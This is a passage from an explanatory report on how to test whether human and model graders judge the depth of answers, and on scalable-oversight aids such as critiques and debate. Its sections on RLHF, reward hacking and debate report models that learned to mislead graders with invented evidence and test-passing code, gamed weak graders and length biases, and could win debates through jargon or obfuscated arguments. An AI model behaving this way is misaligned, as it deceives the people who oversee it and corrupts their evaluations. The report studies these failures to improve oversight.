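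In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a version that works when different people have graded different answers. It repeatedly draws three human grades for each answer, replaces one of them with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most 10 per cent. If the human grades have an alpha of 0.40, the disagreement is 0.60, so the mixed grades must have an alpha above 0.34.

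Of 201 model-dataset combinations, 35 per cent passed this test with the standard prompt. The figure rose to 47 per cent with the best of several prompts for each combination, but this is too optimistic because the best prompt was chosen after seeing the results. About 100 answers were often enough for a clear result. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement among human graders is at least 0.2, because below that the graders may have too little in common for a model to match.

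Passing either test shows that a model resembles the human graders, not that its grades are valid. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for numerical scores, the ideal grader in their test always gives the average of the human scores. A grader that stays close to the usual score can therefore look better than it is. On the dataset of summaries, Mistral's 7B model did at least as well as a typical expert on 62 per cent of ratings, although its scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.54, but it did at least as well as a typical expert on only 48 per cent of ratings. Neither model passed, but their results are a reason for a team to also check whether a model can tell good answers from bad ones.

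The result can also depend on who wrote the answers. *BenGER* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini as a grader of German legal reasoning. The model passed the alternative annotator test on solutions written by people, beating 60 per cent of the human graders, but it beat none of them on those written by language models. Its correlation with human scores for the correctness of the result was 0.76 on the human solutions and 0.62 on the model solutions, and the drop for "problem depth" was about as large or larger. A team grading AI systems should therefore run the test on their answers, even if the model has already passed on students' essays.

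## Checking grades against planted flaws and later outcomes

Graders can agree with each other without grading depth. Better evidence can come from planting flaws in an answer's reasoning to see whether its grade falls, grading text that contains no reasoning, comparing the grades of writers whose expertise is known, or checking grades against how the ideas later turn out.

### Damaging the reasoning

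One way to test whether style sways a grader is to rewrite an answer's style while keeping its ideas. The opposite test damages the ideas while keeping the style and length. The table shows this second test applied to answer A, whose first sentence is left unchanged: "A mirror reverses front and back, not left and right." Suppose people who know the question well would give the whole answer 7 out of 10 and that sentence alone 3.

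| Damage | Second sentence | Reasonable score |
|---|---|---|
| None | We say it swaps left and right because we imagine turning round to face ourselves, and that turn swaps our sides. | 7 |
| Decisive step removed | We say it swaps left and right because, when we stand facing our image, that is how our sides appear. | 3 |
| Inference reversed | We imagine turning round to face ourselves because we say it swaps left and right, and that turn swaps our sides. | 3 to 5 |
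| Irrelevant reason | We say it swaps left and right because our eyes sit side by side, and each sees the glass from its own angle. | 3 or less |

Without the decisive step, the second sentence only restates that the sides look swapped, without explaining why. The answer then deserves no more credit than its first sentence alone, so it should lose the full 4 points. On the SOLO scale it drops two levels, from relational to unistructural. The reason about eyes is no better, since the sides still look swapped with one eye closed. The reversed version deserves a little more credit because it still mentions the imagined turn, and a reader could work out the explanation from that.

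A grader that takes off 1 point when the planted flaws warrant 4 is making a quarter of the right deduction. As with changes of style, a team would need to edit answers to many questions and include harmless edits of the same size for comparison.

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, ran this kind of experiment on 133 papers from major AI conferences. A language model traced each paper's argument from its results to its main finding, then broke one step, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause or adding an unsupported result to the conclusion. This produced 391 damaged versions, and another 540 had only harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout. Twelve automatic reviewers based on language models then reviewed the papers.

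Broken logic had no significantly greater effect than the harmless edits on any reviewer's scores, share of positive comments or number of comments about soundness. Dycke and Gurevych checked that their method could detect a difference by simulating a reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered its score. The effects of damaging and harmless edits differed by an average of 1.70 standard deviations for this simulated reviewer, but never by more than 0.13 for the real ones.

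These reviewers used older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1. The edits were also imperfect. People who checked a sample thought that 90 per cent of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but agreed only weakly about which ones did. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested newer systems on 115 of the damaged papers and counted how often the review listed the flaw as a weakness. The best system did so for 27 per cent of the papers. It had recorded some of the other flaws in its notes but left them out of the review, so a grader can notice a flaw and still give it no weight.

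Recent models did better in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, the weakest system caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. But GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, so it may have caught many errors partly by objecting to so much. Litvak did not check how many of its comments on things other than the planted errors were right.

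All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the preregistration details and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. Omissions matter for judging depth because a shallow answer is more likely to leave out the important reason than to say something false. A test that uses only inserted mistakes could make a grader look much better at judging depth than it is.

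The planted flaws should also vary in importance. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, inserted 1,164 contradictions into 257 papers and measured how far each was from a main claim in a map of the paper's argument. Automatic reviewers detected fewer of the more distant ones, which is the right pattern for a grade of depth. However, human raters found that 34 per cent of a sample of the contradictions did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. A grader might notice the awkward fit and not the error, so the harmless edits used for comparison need to be equally awkward.

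*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested model graders on ordinary answers. When GPT-5.6 Luna scored conversations from 1 to 10, its verdicts changed on 2 to 3 per cent of repeat runs. But it lowered its score by any amount after only 63 to 65 per cent of harmful edits. Some of the edits broke formatting instructions and left the reasoning intact, so the test didn't measure substance alone.

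On school mathematics problems, the same model judged 96 to 97 per cent of unedited answers correctly, but it detected only 41 per cent of the harmful edits written by one language model and 55 per cent of those written by another. A grader can therefore be accurate on ordinary answers and still miss about half of the damaged ones, and the share it misses depends on which model plants the flaws.

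A grader's instructions also affect how well it finds flaws. *FLAWS* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked to review papers but did better when asked specifically for errors. A team should therefore test a grader with the prompt it plans to use. *FLAWS* also cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and recommended the papers, so human graders need testing too.

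### Naming the flaw

A lower score after an answer is damaged is good evidence only if the grader lowered it for the right reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects long answers with experts' notes on their errors, mainly for research on helping people check AI systems' work. Its five datasets cover medicine; university-level mathematics and science; postgraduate science; programming; and a mixture of law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar.

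Some of the errors are a model's own mistakes, and others are deliberate. For the postgraduate science questions, a model drafted misleading solutions, and specialists, most with doctorates, revised 165 of the 198 drafts to try to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet.

Recchia and colleagues asked graders whether each answer was correct or flawed and, if flawed, what the error was. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at telling correct solutions from flawed ones but clearly worse at naming the error. Among the human graders, a Lojban expert classified 92 per cent of sentences correctly and named the error in 87 per cent of the flawed ones. A single clinician, grading medical answers chosen to be difficult, classified 58 per cent correctly and named the error in 34 per cent of the flawed ones.

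The hardest cases were explanations that reached the right verdict on a computer program by faulty reasoning. Human programmers named the same error as the reference in only 26 per cent of these, compared with 60 per cent when the verdict was also wrong. These explanations may be harder partly because they contain several errors to choose from. But a correct verdict can also make people less suspicious of the reasoning behind it, which is a serious problem for anyone grading depth.

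The models in that study date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do better. Even a perfect score would not show that a grader recognises depth, since a shallow answer like B can be free of errors. In Cooper and colleagues' dataset, the pair of critiques about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is a better model for a test of depth, because the grader has to see which critique gives a good reason.

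### Text with no substance

A cruder test is to submit text that means nothing. In 2014 Les Perelman, the critic of long SAT essays, and a group of students wrote the BABEL generator, short for "Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language". It takes up to three keywords and writes grammatical paragraphs full of long words. One essay about privacy began: "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that a commercial scoring program, MY Access!, gave the essay 5.4 out of 6.

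This one essay shows that the program did not require an essay to make sense. Pupils rarely write fluent nonsense, though, so it does not show that the program marked real pupils' essays wrongly. Perelman's demonstration also lacked a control, so we don't know what mark the program would have given genuine essays with the same length and vocabulary, or what mark hurried human markers would have given the nonsense.

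Scoring programs of that period relied heavily on features a computer could count. A current language model would probably recognise BABEL's output as nonsense, so fluent text that misses the question, like answer B, is a harder test.

The best-known test of this kind on people is the Sokal hoax. In 1996 the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published an article in which the physicist Alan Sokal claimed that physical reality is a social and linguistic construct. Sokal had purposely filled it with absurdities about physics and mathematics, as he soon revealed in the magazine *Lingua Franca*.

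The hoax shows that the editors published claims about physics without finding out whether they made sense. But the journal did not use outside reviewers at the time. The editors later said they had found the article odd and asked for cuts, which Sokal refused. They also said they had welcomed a physicist's interest in their field. So Sokal's credentials may have mattered more than any judgement of the article's depth.

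Sokal sent his article to only one journal, and one acceptance from one submission is compatible with any true acceptance rate above about 3 per cent. He also didn't submit a serious article under an unknown name for comparison. He later wrote that not much follows from the mere fact of publication. James Lindsay, Helen Pluckrose and Peter Boghossian sent out 20 hoax papers in 2017 and 2018 and had seven accepted. They had no genuine papers for comparison either, so we can't tell whether the journals were bad at recognising nonsense or just accepted a lot of papers.

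A fair version of the test would mix 20 empty answers with 20 genuine ones of similar length and vocabulary. Graders who pass 18 of the genuine answers and 6 of the empty ones can tell the difference but make mistakes, while those who pass 18 genuine answers and 17 empty ones are probably grading style.

### Writers of known expertise

Another approach is to check whether specialists' answers get higher grades than beginners' answers. Suppose 20 researchers in visual perception and 20 first-year students answer the mirror question. If the grades are the same, either the grader is missing something or the specialists did not give better answers. If the specialists score higher, their answers may be deeper, or the grader may just be rewarding the way specialists write. For example, someone who lectures on optics could have written answer B.

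Hiding who wrote a critique does not solve this. Cooper and colleagues did not show raters the source of each critique, but it was often obvious when a language model had written it.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared research proposals by people and by a model in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style, and Si checked by hand that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small trial, experts guessed whether a person or a model had written each proposal and were right half the time, no better than chance. Asking people to guess the source is a useful check for any comparison of this kind, because if they can still tell the groups apart, a grader may be doing so too.

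Some differences, such as length, can survive the rewriting. The model's proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, and a rewrite that preserves all the content will probably leave some of that gap. Rewriting can also remove too much. For instance, replacing "vertical axis" with a vaguer phrase could lose a distinction that made the specialist's answer deeper.

An author's expertise is also an unreliable guide to the quality of any single answer. Of the 49 researchers who wrote proposals for Si and colleagues, 37 thought of their idea on the spot. On average, they ranked it in about the top 43 per cent of their past ideas, so most did not submit their best work.

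### Waiting for outcomes

Si and colleagues also designed their study so that the ideas could be tested later. The 49 language-processing researchers each proposed a new way of prompting language models on one of seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving mathematics. A program based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas on the same topics. Then 79 researchers scored the ideas from 1 to 10 in 298 reviews, without knowing where the ideas came from.

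The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ones (5.64 versus 4.84) and slightly less feasible (6.34 versus 6.61). The reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but at only 0.10 with feasibility.

The reviewers did not agree much with each other, either. Si and colleagues repeatedly split each idea's reviewers in half and used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas. The other half's scores matched these high or low placements 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The best model grader reached 53.3 per cent.

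In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the model's. Each researcher received a random idea from their preferred topics and could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from wrote 181 reviews of the results.

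| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that reviewers had overrated the model's ideas than that the human ideas were better.

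Luck may explain some of the fall. The 24 ideas from the model had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all the model's ideas in the first study. If some of those high ratings were lucky, a second set of ratings would be lower whatever the experiments found. But luck accounts for at most about half a point of the fall, which was nearly two points.

The reviews suggest a better explanation, which is that reviewers often assumed before the experiments that a method would work. One wrote that everything depended on how the experiments turned out. Afterwards, nearly all of them discussed the results, and many noticed weaknesses they could have raised earlier, such as heavy computing requirements and missing comparisons with other methods. The researchers had also replaced human evaluations with automatic ones in six of the model's ideas, but leaving those six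 out did not change the conclusions.

The first ratings barely predicted the later ones. The correlation between the overall scores was 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the model's. Noise in the ratings would have lowered these correlations even if the quality of every idea had stayed the same. For example, if the two sets of averages had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the expected correlation would be at most √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.55. With so few ideas, a true correlation of 0.3 would also fit both results. The first ratings may have had some predictive value, but there is no sign that they had much.

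Later outcomes are a fair test of a score for expected effectiveness but a weaker test of a score for depth, because a shallow trick can outperform every rival method and a deep idea can fail because of a detail. Many questions, including the one about mirrors, have no later outcome to check a grade against.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used published results so that they didn't have to wait for outcomes. They took pairs of methods compared in the same paper, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked which method had done better on most of the benchmarks. For 45 difficult pairs, five researchers experienced in the topic each made a prediction. The majority prediction was right for 48.9 per cent of the pairs, no better than chance.

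Individual researchers agreed with the majority 75.1 per cent of the time, only a little more than chance would produce. Each researcher's own vote counted towards the majority, and if five people toss coins, each will match the majority of the five about 69 per cent of the time. The researchers also often chose the more mathematically complex method when it had done worse, much as Eriksson's participants were impressed by an irrelevant equation.

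Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search the literature. It was right on 64.4 per cent of the 45 pairs and 77 per cent of a larger set of 1,585. Leading models of the time, without this training, did no better than guessing. The trained system also predicted the results of projects from Si and colleagues' study and was right in 21 of 33 cases. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is weak evidence that the system works on new ideas.

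*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar gain with a much smaller model, which reached 77.1 per cent after training on pairs from public leaderboards. Graders trained on outcomes may become useful for choosing which ideas to try, but they learn to predict success on benchmarks, not depth.

Few teams test their grades against outcomes. Ma and colleagues used two model graders to compare research proposals on 100 topics, with expected effectiveness as one of the criteria, but carried out none of the proposals. Cost is one reason such tests are rare. At the rates Si and colleagues published, their 43 projects and the reviews cost about $120,000, excluding computing. The other tests are much cheaper, so a team should normally start with those.

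| Test | What it detects | Cost | Reason to distrust the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged reasoning | Graders who overlook missing or faulty reasons | Someone who knows each question must edit the answers and check them | Scores fall little more after damage than after harmless edits |
| Text with no substance | Graders who reward style alone | Low, though it needs genuine answers for comparison | Empty answers score about as well as genuine ones of similar length and vocabulary |
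| Writers of known expertise | Graders who rely on an expert style | Recruiting both groups and rewriting their answers in one style | The specialists' lead disappears when style and length are the same |
| Later outcomes | Graders who prefer ideas that sound promising but fail | Months of work, and thousands of dollars per project | Grades fail to predict results across a large number of ideas |

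## Grading answers beyond the grader's expertise

A grader who can't follow an answer can't judge its depth directly. They can rely on signs that usually go with expertise, such as a confident tone, technical terms or the author's reputation, or they can get help understanding the answer. The signs work fairly well for ordinary essays but less well for answers from a language model trained to earn high grades, since the easiest way for the model to earn a higher grade may be to produce more of the signs.

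A grader may need only a simple hint. If a physics teacher takes answer B for the textbook account of mirrors, someone can point out that everything in it applies equally to up and down. The teacher can check this in a minute without learning more optics, even if they would never have thought of it. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people supervise AI outputs they could not evaluate unaided.

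### Training on graders' approval

Companies commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's choices between answers grades the chatbot's answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

They trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests of their own. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes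 for each reading question and ten for each program.

| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the accuracy of the answers. Graders spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not putting in less effort. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the graders' own tests. The trained reading-comprehension model invented more believable evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

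The size of these effects is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, attribute much of the result to major bugs. The reward models were never given the text a question was about, and the model in training was given so little of it that it usually couldn't have worked out the answer. After they supplied the full texts and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy to about 70 per cent. They repeated only one of the three settings and left out the human graders. Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the text from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people with no time to check a long source.

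The criticism is a good reason not to treat the experiment as representative of ordinary training. But a reward model without access to the text is similar to a grader who can't follow the answer, so the original set-up may be closer to the problem here. The result seems fragile, though. When Chandna and colleagues cut the texts again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose.

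In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. On a shopping-advice benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, using the weaker Flash Lite to grade whether each solution was correct. As training went on, the grader became less accurate, and rewards rose while the share of correct solutions fell. The grader could read the whole question and solution, so missing text can't explain the result.

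In all these experiments, the researchers could check the answers independently of the graders. A team that trains a model on grades for depth has no answer key, so if the model learned to imitate depth, its rising grades would look like progress.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Philosophers have studied a version of this problem. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

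A novice usually can't check the premises of an expert's argument, but may notice when one of two experts answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman thinks this difference is some evidence of greater expertise. He is more cautious about quick and smooth replies, because coaching can produce them. A language model can reply quickly and smoothly to almost any objection, whether or not it is right, so a grader can infer almost nothing about its answers from their smoothness.

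Agreement is worth more if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose a grader says "deep" about 80 per cent of deep answers and 20 per cent of shallow ones. That verdict multiplies the odds that an answer is deep by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If a second grader is equally good and makes independent mistakes, the same verdict from both multiplies the odds by 16. But if the second grader simply copies the first, the figure stays at 4. In Goldman's analysis, Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if

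Among answers that grader X calls deep, grader Y is more likely to call the deep ones deep than the shallow ones.

Full independence isn't necessary. Y could read X's reasons, look for objections and agree only after finding none that work.

Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception is a follower who chose carefully whom to follow, since that choice is evidence about the leader. This exception would not apply to copies of one language model, because they did not choose to agree with each other. Models from different companies are more independent, but they can still share errors.

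Training can also produce worthless agreement. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model earned rewards when its answers to the same science question agreed. It learned to give "0" as the final answer to different questions. In one case, it worked out the correct answer, 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward.

Credentials are a form of agreement too, because they show that the people who awarded them were satisfied. Benchmark scores are the nearest equivalent for a model. High scores are a good reason to expect correct answers to similar questions, but they are weak evidence of whether a particular answer is deep.

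An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38 per cent of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug company sponsors. A novice can trust an expert without a financial interest more. For language models, the nearest thing to an interest is training that rewards answers people approve of. This training is so common that comparing two chatbots may not reveal the bias. Goldman likewise warns that novices have trouble detecting a bias that affects a whole field.

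Alvin Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Most people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can conclude that they have real expertise. Track records work well for models that repair programs or make forecasts, and a team can collect thousands of results quickly. However, a company can replace a model overnight, and the old version's record may not apply to the new one. A record of correct answers also doesn't show that the answers were deep.

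*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes assessing an issue oneself from assessing the people who testify about it, and accepts that the first is extremely unpromising for a novice. This is awkward for grading, because a grade should describe the answer, not its author. Goldman's evidence can help a grader decide whether to believe an answer, but they need help assessing the answer itself to grade its depth.

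### Splitting an answer into parts

One way to help graders is to divide an answer into claims and inferences, have someone check each one, and combine the verdicts. Wen also led a 2024 experiment of this kind, *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*. A language model split faulty programs into simpler pieces for people to repair. With this help, non-experts solved 33.3 per cent more problems and worked 3.3 times as fast. The problems had known answers, because tests could show whether a repaired program worked.

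Small errors add up when an answer has many parts. A grader who judges each part correctly 95 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of judging all 20 parts correctly. Further checks can help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person checking one model's answer over several rounds. By its analysis, if a check passes a false claim 30 per cent of the time and the person carries out the check wrongly 10 per cent of the time, a false claim survives one round at most 40 per cent of the time and four independent rounds less than 3 per cent of the time. But if the person misunderstands the subject in the same way each time, the extra rounds may achieve nothing.

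A more serious problem for grading depth is that an answer can miss the point even when every part of it is right, as answer B does. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found this in models' solutions to hard science problems. Some solutions avoided the analysis that a problem was meant to test, for instance by using bisection, which finds a number by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. Such a solution can be correct at every step. When a program that checked individual steps was used to detect these shortcuts, only about 42 per cent of the solutions it flagged had taken one. Model graders that looked for shortcuts directly still missed some on problems beyond their own ability, even though these were benchmark problems with known answers.

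As with a checklist, someone who splits up an answer to grade it therefore needs to include a part about how the whole fits together, and has to understand the question to write that part.

### Critiques written by a model

A model can also write a critique for the grader to read alongside the answer. Researchers at OpenAI tested this on summaries in 2022 and on model-written programs in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the critiques helped people find flaws but sometimes included invented problems. The 2022 study also found that larger models' answers were harder to criticise, but that these models were also better critics.

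Elasky and colleagues had strong models solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and weaker models judge whether the solutions were right. In one condition, the judge was given the solution and further arguments for it. In another, it was also given a critic's assessment, which could support or oppose the solution. The table shows how much adding the critic improved the judge's score, on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally.

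| Model that solved and criticised | Judge | Task | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The bottom two differences could easily be due to chance. In the three successful pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further replies made no measurable difference.

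Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critique helps if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairs where the critique did not help, the critics were no better than the judges, and the judges did less checking after receiving a critique. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

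The result for Gemini 3 Flash is encouraging for graders who lack expertise, because the model could solve only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles itself. If a critic points to a square that breaks the pattern, a judge can check that square without solving the puzzle. The objection that answer B applies equally to up and down is just as easy to check. But a critic could also object to answer A by saying that people can see a mirror image as reversed without imagining a turn. A novice would have little idea how much this objection, which resembles Cox's, weakens the answer.

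Critics can also make training on a weak grader safer. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic that was rewarded for persuading the grader that a solution was wrong, the grader's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 when the reward came from the answer key. More importantly, the share did not fall with further training, so a team without an answer key would not have to guess when to stop.

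In early trials, however, the critic learned to exploit the grader's bias towards length, writing longer and longer critiques and winning almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle flaw. This could matter more for depth than for mathematics, where one wrong line may be enough to refute a solution. Elasky's and Kenton's experiments both used questions with known answers, though Kenton and colleagues did not use those answers in the training with the critic.

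### Debate between models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a fuller version in 2018, in which two models argue for different answers, respond to each other over several rounds, and a judge picks the winner. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than refuting one. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a mathematical argument that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can do only a feasible amount of checking can reach the right answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE. These problems need a manageable amount of memory but may take an astronomical amount of time to solve. In practice, debaters play imperfectly and judges make mistakes.

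The best-known early success with debate came from Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024. Their debaters argued about a story the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. But the debaters could quote the story, so some of the gain probably came from information the judges lacked. Another 2024 study found weaker and less consistent benefits when judges could see everything relevant, which is closer to the position of a grader who has the whole answer but can't follow it.

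In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared several forms of oversight. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the overseen system became stronger.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates on 507 people who were not experts in the topics. The questions were about scientific and technical developments such as "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules. In the basic condition, people chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a comparison condition, where a single model argued for one statement, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

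The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but final accuracy was still low. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right, and the margin of error includes 50 per cent, the accuracy expected from guessing. The difference in final accuracy between the two conditions could also be due to chance. Debate seems to have helped people give up false beliefs, but the result does not show that they became reliable judges.

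Combining human judges' separate verdicts helped more than having the judges talk. When Carro and colleagues did this, giving more weight to confident verdicts, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debates to 65.3 per cent after them. Group discussion after a debate did not help. Among model judges with no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance.

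Debaters can also win by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated emphasis on early information. Together, these techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The estimate for jargon alone was 7.2 points, but none of the four effects was statistically significant on its own.

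Liu and colleagues used only manipulated debates that had shifted at least one model judge's verdict in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The 8.6-point figure therefore reflects techniques selected for their effect, not the usual effect of jargon or length. But training a model to win debates could also select such techniques. This experiment and the other debate experiments here used questions with known answers, so none of them shows whether debate helps people recognise depth.

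### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The best-known theoretical objection to debate concerns obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. Suppose a model defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument in which one step is wrong, but neither debater knows which. An honest opponent who challenges a step at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the error. The opponent can say that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge could not tell the two cases apart. Splitting the argument into parts doesn't help if nobody can tell which part is wrong.

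Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues have published two mathematical replies. The first, from 2023, is a form of debate in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. The second, from 2025, deals with obfuscation more directly. It is called prover–estimator debate:

1. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
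3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In the example, it could give each of the 100 steps a 99 per cent chance of being correct. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has a 37 per cent chance of being sound (0.99¹⁰⁰). A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is will struggle to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

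The guarantee assumes that the prover can find an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in the estimates. If the estimate for each step were 99.9 per cent instead of 99, the argument's chance of being sound would be 90 per cent. Hardly anyone could tell which estimate is right for a single step, yet the verdict depends on it. Many true claims may have arguments that avoid this problem, but nobody knows whether the deepest answers do.

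### Checking whether a model's views are consistent

The aids described so far have mostly been tested against known answers, which a consistency check doesn't need. ACCoRD, the consistency part of Cooper and colleagues' Conceptual Reasoning Index, collects probabilities or preferences on related questions from separate copies of a model. It then checks whether the replies obey constraints, such as the rule that two claims together can't be more probable than either one alone.

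Cooper and colleagues had models write nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types and filtered them automatically. They approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards the index. In August 2026, the best models still scored well below perfect. Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain about when models would reach a perfect score.

A consistency test is more useful when a model fails it than when it passes. A model that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, which is a good reason not to trust its reasoning on that subject. But a model could be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, for example by explaining the mirror puzzle with optics alone. It can also give consistent probabilities without explaining anything. A grader could use the test to decide which answers need more scrutiny, but not to award a high grade.

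### Mathematics and the limits of proof

One wrong step can ruin a mathematical proof, just as it can ruin the 100-step argument. But if someone writes the proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step. A person who can't follow the proof can then know that the theorem is true, as long as they check that its formal statement means what it is supposed to mean.

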